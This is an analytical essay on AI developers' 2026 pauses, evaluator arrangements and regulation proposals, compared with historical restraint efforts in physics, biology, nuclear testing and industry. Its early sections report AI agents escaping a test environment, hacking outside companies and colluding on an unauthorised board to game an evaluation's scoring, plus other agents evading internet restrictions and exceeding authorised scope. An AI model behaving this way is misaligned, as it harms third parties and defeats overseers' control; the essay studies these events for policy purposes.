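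An earlier appeal, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No developer stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI the same year. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then, because developers wouldn't have known what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so he compares studying their risks to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He argues that today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. The distinction is reasonable, but it also excuses every company that ignored the letter, including his own.

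### A conditional offer, an escape and a petition

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause frontier development, according to Axios. In *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did the same. No developer had a way to prove this at the time, so the offer required nothing of Anthropic.

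Five weeks later, OpenAI lost control of some of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got out of a locked test environment onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios reports that they also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and that they did all this to score higher on the evaluation.

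METR investigated, and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored, rather than to get the answers.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. The delay is a problem for any agreement between developers, because a company can't promise its rivals much about systems it isn't watching closely.

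Amodei wrote that the agents had essentially acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet. He also urged every developer to act as if the incident had happened to it. Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

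That summer, the employees' petition *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. It didn't ask employers to slow down on their own. Axios reports that some signatories went further in their own statements. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and his colleague Alex Zhao warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, as in the Manhattan Project.

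Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, and that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials. This makes the petition weaker evidence of a staff revolt and suggests that at least one company wanted someone else to impose the slowdown.

### Amodei's three steps and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps, which developers and governments could take out of order:

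1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

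He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and called on governments to require it of other developers. A company that admits evaluators can still develop at full speed, so this step matters mainly because evaluators could make a later promise to slow down believable.

Amodei gave one reason besides the Hugging Face attack for changing his mind. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. As a sign that this was happening beyond Anthropic, he linked to *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published six days earlier.

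The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* quotes Altman's reply: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". He promised to admit evaluators too. Two days later he wrote that this meant accepting slower progress than would otherwise be possible.

According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman also said OpenAI now writes a safety case before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and a safety case is a structured argument that an activity is safe enough. Altman thought older policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, focused too much on finished models. The July attack supports this view, since the agents escaped during a test.

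Musk posted "Dario is right". According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis runs, also supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, disagreed with it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing".

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If every company already holds back its own unsafe models for long enough, they don't need to coordinate. But the employees who signed the petition, some of them at Meta, believed that competition was stopping companies from waiting that long.

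### Which work the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work in the second half of 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's August pauses, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announces Anthropic's. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also cancelled a model release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

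| Date of announcement or report | Company | What it stopped | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger security controls | OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; also its largest planned training run of this kind, until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
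| 31 August | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests by outside parties; riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Claude models had broken into three organisations |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Most remaining training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training had got around internet restrictions |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests |
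| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January | No incident, according to Amodei |

The September pause was the widest. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, though the company gave no figure. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused 25 percent of its production engineering projects during a security sprint. OpenAI moved the engineers to securing its systems.

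Anthropic also used its delay for security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the training delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

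Six weeks is a modest delay. If the length of task Anthropic's models can complete doubles every four months, and the delay pushes back all later progress by six weeks, then on any given date the longest tasks its models could complete would be about 21 percent shorter than without the delay.

The companies also kept releasing new models. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after news broke that OpenAI had shelved its next release. 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) and other reports show that few customers could use Argon at first. The Tribune cites the Washington Post, which questioned how the companies' safety commitments would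 affect what they did.

These releases didn't break any promise. Neither Amodei nor Altman had offered to stop releasing models, and a company has usually trained a model well before it goes on sale. Anthropic's training record is more awkward. According to The Indian Express, the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October, the last in September or October, while its chief executive was calling for a slower pace.

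### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic brought in its first embedded evaluators about a month after promising to. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, but customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits.

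METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can demand redactions in what it calls narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR does but can publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the bottom tier, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

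The parties bargained hard over the terms. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic became more open as they went on. METR had asked developers for private interviews with staff and prompt publication. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, praises both companies for letting evaluators in but argues that they have fallen short of the employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to hide.

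A report METR published on 5 November shows what redaction can do, although it came from a separate project that began before Amodei's promise. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI itself.

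METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative for their conclusions about risk, so readers can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic told the evaluators that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

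Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. But he argued that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both points seem right to me. A detailed enough proof that one company is moving dangerously fast could also help the others catch up.

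The public still learned that Anthropic's capabilities were growing about twice as fast as a year earlier, and an Anthropic co-founder said that many of METR's conclusions matched his. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

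Some critics doubt that six people are enough. In comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said the six would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that things would go unreviewed. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. In the same article, John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Six people may well miss problems, but they will probably find more than outsiders with no access would.

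Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects that evaluators have little power if nobody can penalise the company they evaluate. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank for serious problems. METR can only publish its findings, and the company that chose it can choose another evaluator next time.

Publishing METR's findings can still put pressure on Anthropic, because customers, employees and, since Anthropic went public in November, shareholders can react to them. Other developers could also punish a broken promise that evaluators exposed, but only if they learned enough from METR to respond and had evaluators of their own whose findings Anthropic could trust.

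### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the voluntary accord that he called "morally binding". Its commitments on internal controls and outside audits were more specific than the general support of mid-September, but it did not limit the speed of development. Nvidia signed although its chief executive had opposed a slowdown, and Meta signed two weeks after Zuckerberg questioned the need for one.

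Under the deadlines that followed a meeting on 3 December, the outside auditors are due a month before the minimum standards for internal controls, so they may start work before they know what standards to apply. Auditors also don't have to work inside the company the way METR does at Anthropic, although Amodei thinks the accord calls for similar steps.

The deadlines make the accord easier to check than the September statements, because nobody can tell whether Google or SpaceXAI has kept a promise to support a slower pace.

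### The essays of 30 November

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with five principles for legislation:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the developers.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside frontier developers.
4. Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Developers pace the frontier.

Amodei's proposals would let public agencies or licensed private testers block a company from training or deploying a model, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. METR has no such power. Amodei has therefore largely accepted Karpf's objection, at least as an argument about what the law should add.

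He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. This puts him at odds with part of a package already in Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the package's main safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. But the package would also override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow," said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a vote on a combined bill in December.

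Anthropic adopted a weak version of the speed limit without waiting for a law. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for all developers. He said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait, and that even a short one prevents developers from immediately using a new model to build its successor.

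The difference between 14 and 60 days could be large. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every 60 days, which is plausible given that Anthropic finished three between July and October. Its researchers could use the newest model for 46 of every 60 days with a 14-day wait, but never with a 60-day wait, because the next model would be ready by the time the wait ended.

Altman and Brockman published their own essay a few hours after Amodei's. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want laboratories to agree on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far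 beyond human understanding.

OpenAI thinks the most promising basis for these thresholds is perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, while one that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its own scores.

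Pachocki, who had presented the idea a week earlier, admitted that developers would find it hard to compare their scores. He also admitted that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI. This gap is serious because OpenAI's August pauses were about reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at long tasks without making it much better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone might not have applied to the work that worried OpenAI most. Outsiders also can't verify the perplexity scores, which come from internal code.

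Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability. The two companies disagree mainly over who decides. Anthropic wants legislation, while OpenAI's essay describes standards that laboratories agree on and gives governments no specific role. The essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

### Whether any of this was cooperation

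| Promise | What followed | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | Six METR employees started work by mid-October | METR, subject to redactions |
| OpenAI does the same | OpenAI negotiated over what evaluators could publish | The evaluators, if OpenAI lets them describe their access |
| OpenAI writes safety cases before large reinforcement learning runs | Altman says it does | OpenAI, and anyone it shows them to |
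| Anthropic delays pretraining until January | Amodei says it moved the start from November | METR, if it sees the original schedule |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capability research | Anthropic announced an experimental version | METR, if it can see how researchers use new models |
| OpenAI publishes its perplexity scores | OpenAI made the commitment in November | Anyone can see the scores, but outsiders can't reproduce them |
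| Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI support a slower pace | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon within three weeks | Nobody, because neither said how much slower |

On one reading of this record, informal restraint worked for a time. Two close rivals stopped valuable work, and one admitted outside evaluators within weeks, though no law required either step. Both seem to have lost time they could have spent on more capable models. They did more than they had in 2023, and more than the players in Intelligence Rising did when the facilitator offered them a delay.

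We can't tell whether the attempt slowed AI development as a whole. METR's estimate of faster progress covers a full year, most of it before Amodei's first essay, so it doesn't show that the September promises failed. But no measurement from after the promises shows a slower pace. The companies may also have used the time to fix problems that would have delayed them later.

A more sceptical reading is that each company was acting in its own interest. Each of OpenAI's pauses, and Anthropic's in August, followed an incident or a worrying result involving the company's own models. A company whose agents have just hacked another business has good reasons to stop and investigate, whatever its rivals are doing.

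Anthropic's November delay is the best counterexample, because Amodei insists that no incident prompted it. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as writing that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. But the delay was also partly in the newly listed company's own interest, because better security protects its most valuable product from thieves.

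Selfish players can cooperate in repeated games, so self-interest alone doesn't count against cooperation. It matters more that neither company publicly made a pause depend on a rival's, or threatened to resume if a rival didn't follow. OpenAI complained in November that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Companies in that position can still restrain themselves, but they can't reward each other's restraint or punish a lack of it. Only the promise to admit evaluators drew a promise that outsiders could recognise as matching.

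Amodei was already asking governments in September to require embedded evaluators, and he said then that some forms of coordination would need their support. The turn to legislation therefore doesn't look like a new admission that voluntary restraint can't last, even though he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as thezvi quotes him. Anthropic's 14-day wait is better evidence of how far he believes the company can go while its rivals don't wait at all, because he thinks the right wait is four to six times as long and Anthropic could adopt it immediately.

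Others suspect the companies want regulation for their own benefit. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company shapes the rules to suit itself, for example by supporting requirements that smaller competitors can't afford. Amodei replied that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

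That exemption protects start-ups but not mid-sized challengers, which would have to spend proportionately more than Anthropic on auditors and evaluators. A mandatory wait is harder to explain as capture, because it would fall on whichever company had just built the best model. Followers could use the time to catch up, unless they had to wait just as long after each of their own advances. If Amodei's proposals were mainly a way to protect the industry's leaders, we would also expect those leaders to support them, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the proposals' reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

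## How informal restraint has fared in other fields

The AI companies' pauses of 2026 are too recent to show whether informal restraint lasts. Physicists, biologists, nuclear powers and two hazardous industries tried it earlier, and we know how their attempts turned out.

### Physicists who tried to keep fission results secret

In January 1939, physicists in New York heard about fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. If each split releases more than one new neutron, a chain reaction can follow, which might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had been thinking about chain reactions for more than five years, feared what dictatorships would do with such a reaction. He wanted physicists outside those countries to share their results privately instead of publishing them.

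In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs the attempt from letters, cables and interviews. Szilard first asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he had urged Joliot not to publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. In the letter itself he was more tentative, and said a cable would follow if the New York physicists agreed on anything. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own uranium research without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French group assumed Szilard had given up. In March they published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

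Later that month, Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded a reluctant Fermi to hold back Columbia's own papers, and on 31 March a friend of Szilard's cabled Paris with a full proposal. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British physicists and another American group, in Washington, agreed. Joliot called the proposal very reasonable but too late, and decided to publish.

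Joliot's colleagues later gave several reasons for his refusal to join the pact. He believed in open science, and the team risked losing credit, and perhaps money for nuclear power research, to anyone who published first. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. An American news release had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the same discovery. Smyth writes instead, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, that Joliot apparently refused because of a letter in *Physical Review* submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. In both versions, Joliot took a publication as a sign that the pact was failing, although nobody had broken a promise.

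On 22 April, Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both governments began to support research.

American physicists tried again to keep their findings secret in 1940, when the government's uranium committee left the decision to them. One of their secrets may have been very valuable. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for building a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but he agreed when a senior colleague asked too. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's neutron absorption and turned to deuterium, but never got enough of it.

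In June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, without realising that it mattered for weapons. Other scientists, including some in Britain, protested. By then, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had begun asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. (Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April, Weart to around June.) A committee of physicists decided which papers to withhold, and Breit expected to publish those eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled everything American journals printed about fission, without government involvement.

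German troops were overrunning France at the time, which changed many minds. Breit's plan was also easier to keep to than Szilard's, because it covered only one country and a physicist who wanted to break it needed an editor's help. Neither attempt slowed the research. The secrecy of 1940 probably helped one side win a race, so it is a better precedent for guarding dangerous information than for slowing research.

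### Biologists who stopped some experiments

Biologists went further in 1974 and gave up experiments as well as publications. They had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms, and some worried that the altered microbes could be dangerous. In April, the biochemist Paul Berg convened a small group that included James Watson. The group published an open letter in *Science* on 26 July, asking colleagues to hold off until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

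The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, about seven months after the letter. Some 150 scientists from around the world attended, along with lawyers, and they developed safety guidelines under which research could resume. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, issued its own guidelines. Laboratories that took its money had to follow them, and a university that ignored them could lose its grants. Companies spending their own money weren't bound by them.

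Nobody inspected laboratories during the moratorium, so "universally observed" can only mean that no breach came to light. But biologists had little to gain from secret experiments, because academic careers depend on publishing, and publishing would have exposed the breach. An AI developer, by contrast, can train a model secretly and still use it internally.

Scientists also gave up little by pausing, because the pause covered only certain experiments and everyone knew that a conference would soon reconsider it. They also expected to deal with the same colleagues, journals and funders for decades after the conference. There was little commercial pressure yet, although Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause. Genentech, an early biotechnology company, was not founded until 1976.

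### The nuclear test moratorium

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. It had finished its largest series of tests so far only days earlier, so it gave up little by stopping. That summer, experts meeting in Geneva concluded that a system for detecting tests was technically feasible. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations on a test ban began.

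The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing before the American suspension started. Time's *The Atom Tumult Fallout* reported that Western monitors had counted four explosions in the Arctic, and that Moscow radio said the country had been "forced to resume". The American moratorium still began on 31 October, and by November the Soviet Union had stopped again. The three powers refrained from testing for nearly three years on the basis of matching declarations, without a treaty.

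Large explosions in the air were easy to detect from abroad, but small underground ones were not, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. According to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023), the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy and find out that it had exaggerated its arsenal. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections in reply to an American suggestion of 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, after it had resumed testing.

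The Soviet government announced on 31 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and started the next day. The new series included the largest explosions ever. The United States retaliated within about two weeks, resuming underground tests on 15 September, and began a series in the Pacific the following April. In a simple repeated game, such quick detection and punishment of a breach should make cooperation easy to sustain.

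One explanation is that monitors could detect the tests but not the preparations for them. *Time* reported in 1958 that the United States needed 18 months to prepare a full-scale test. American experts inferred from this, according to the magazine, that the Soviet Union had begun planning its next series before finishing the last one. If Soviet preparations in 1961 took nearly as long, the real delay before anyone could respond was much longer than it looked. Similarly, an evaluator could confirm that an AI developer hasn't started a training run without knowing whether it is buying chips and preparing data for one.

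The moratorium had also lost support before it ended. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had not agreed to stop testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The National Security Archive (2003) describes pressure on both sides, including demands that American presidents allow tests of small battlefield weapons. Khrushchev claimed that his government had been forced to act, but a contemporary report in Time blamed him for creating the tension he complained about. Negotiators didn't reach a treaty until 1963, and it still allowed underground tests.

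### The chemical industry's code of conduct

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In response to this decline, the main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members, about 180 companies, to take part.

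Members adopted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but didn't specify how much pollution to cut. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress every year, and sent the results to the association. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the association hadn't expelled any company for failing to comply. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of sanctions was partly due to antitrust law, which often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

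King and Lenox tested whether members of the programme cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency on their releases of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

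King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because adding up pounds of pollution would have been misleading. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of each size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that level. A company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, with larger facilities counting more.

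| Question | What King and Lenox found |
|---|---|
| Who joined? | Larger, better-known companies, and those that polluted more than others in the same line of business |
| Did members improve faster than non-members? | No, they improved more slowly |
| Did companies change after joining or leaving? | No statistically significant effect |
| Did the industry improve faster after the programme began? | Yes, but members improved no faster than they had before |

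Comparing companies before and after they joined can't show much, because few joined or left after 1990, but it does suggest caution about saying that membership made companies worse. The firmer conclusion is that King and Lenox found no sign that the programme made members clean up faster. But members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier, and the study didn't measure emergencies or transport, which the codes also covered.

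Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry over the period, but comparing members with non-members shows that the association would have been wrong to claim its members' progress as a success. AI companies that credit a voluntary accord for safer models would need a similar comparison, which is difficult when nearly every leading developer has signed.

King and Lenox think some companies joined to hide poor performance. Membership made careful and careless companies look alike, and gave a company some protection if it later had an accident. Members also shared a reputation more directly than they shared the harm from pollution, and a trade association can improve an industry's reputation without cutting its emissions. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) adds free riding to these problems, since the whole industry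 often suffers when self-regulation fails.

The programme later adopted a new management system and a mandatory security programme that third parties verify, according to a defender quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the same article, Lenox attributed the industry's overall improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* summarises King's view of what works: pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules.

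### Nuclear companies that inspect each other

Askell and colleagues use the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an inspection body, as an example of shared downside. American nuclear companies founded it in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission had told them to set and police their own standards, beyond what the law required. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, 27 in all, according to a document published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

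INPO sends a team of about 20 people to inspect each plant. Many are on loan from other utilities, so they know how plants work and take ideas back to their own companies. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, found that inspections were about 17 months apart on average. INPO can't fine a utility or shut down a plant. In a presentation at Stanford, its former president, James Ellis, listed the ways it applies pressure, including numerical grades, tough language, follow-up, peer pressure and insurance rates.

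The reports are confidential, but they go to the other utilities and to an insurer that the utilities set up to cover property damage and the cost of replacement electricity, which can take poor reports into account. INPO told GAO that publishing the reports would make staff less candid and lead utilities to defend themselves instead of trying to improve. But GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had identified a safety problem and issued no public notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices anyway.

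The NRC also makes INPO's criticism harder to ignore. Its inspectors read INPO's reports, although they can't normally base regulatory action on them, and GAO found no evidence that the agency used the reports in place of its own inspections. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice disclosed its assessment of a utility to the NRC, which then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

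INPO has lasted for more than 45 years, and the United States hasn't had another accident like Three Mile Island in that time. This is weak evidence of INPO's effect, because such accidents are rare, the NRC was inspecting the same plants, and no comparable group of American plants stayed outside INPO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites better evidence from a 1998 MIT modelling study, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so utilities had a financial reason to follow INPO's advice. Government regulation also meant that utilities competed less than most companies, and they had little to gain by spending less on safety than others did.

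New reactor companies are now testing how much INPO's system depends on its original members. Of nine companies in a government programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, which has support from Sam Altman, said it hoped to join. A third said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Many of these companies haven't built a reactor yet and haven't seen the savings that INPO's members have. Companies that enter the AI industry later could similarly resist an agreement made among today's leaders.

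### Which conditions went with success

| Attempt | Parties | Could others see a breach? | Would one party's failure hurt the rest? | Outside sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Laboratories in four countries | Yes, once a paper appeared | Yes, if it helped a dictatorship build a bomb | None | Collapsed within days of the full proposal |
| Fission secrecy, 1940 | American physicists and journals | Yes, before printing | Yes, for the same reason | Editors could refuse to print | Full control of American publications within weeks |
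| Recombinant DNA pause | Biologists in many countries | Mainly through publications | Yes, an accident could discredit the field | None until the funding rules of 1976 | No known breach in seven months |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Three states | Yes, except for small underground tests | Partly, through fallout, but each side also gained from its own tests | None | Nearly three years of restraint, then renewed testing |
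| Responsible Care | About 180 companies | Rarely, because the codes set no pollution targets | Yes, through the industry's reputation | None in practice | Members improved no faster than others |
| INPO | All American nuclear utilities | Yes, to inspectors and other members | Yes, one accident could stop the whole industry | Regulator and insurer | Still operating, with better plant reliability |

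The moratorium ended even though it had only three parties and the breach was obvious. Responsible Care's members shared a reputation, but some joined without improving. Their emissions were public, but nobody had promised a particular level, so no one could use the data to show that a promise had been broken. AI developers that set their own safety thresholds could create a similar problem.

Outside sanctions help explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care, and King and Lenox draw the same conclusion. But the biologists managed without sanctions for a short time, when they had little to lose by stopping or to gain by cheating. Frontier developers could lose far more from a long slowdown, and might gain a great deal from a secret advance. In those respects they are more like the nuclear powers in 1961 than the biologists in 1974.

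These cases are also famous ones that people chose to study, not a random sample. A moratorium that ends with the largest bomb in history is well documented, but an agreement that never gets past a private conversation usually leaves no record. Even a random sample of six attempts would be too small to separate the effects of the four conditions, which can be present or absent in 16 combinations. INPO had all four, along with weak competition and savings for its members, so its record can't show which of these an AI agreement could do without.

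## How an agreement to restrain AI could speed it up

INPO has lasted partly because a regulator and an insurer have backed its criticism. Frontier developers who want a lasting slowdown may likewise need an agreement that someone can enforce. But an agreement to limit AI development could speed it up, at least for a time. Developers might rush to finish work before the limit starts, work harder on anything it doesn't cover, or catch up quickly when it ends. The agreement might also help rivals learn from the leader, make fast development look safe, or persuade governments that AI is a race worth winning.

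No treaty has limited frontier training so far, so most of the evidence comes from theoretical models and from other industries.

### A rush before the start date

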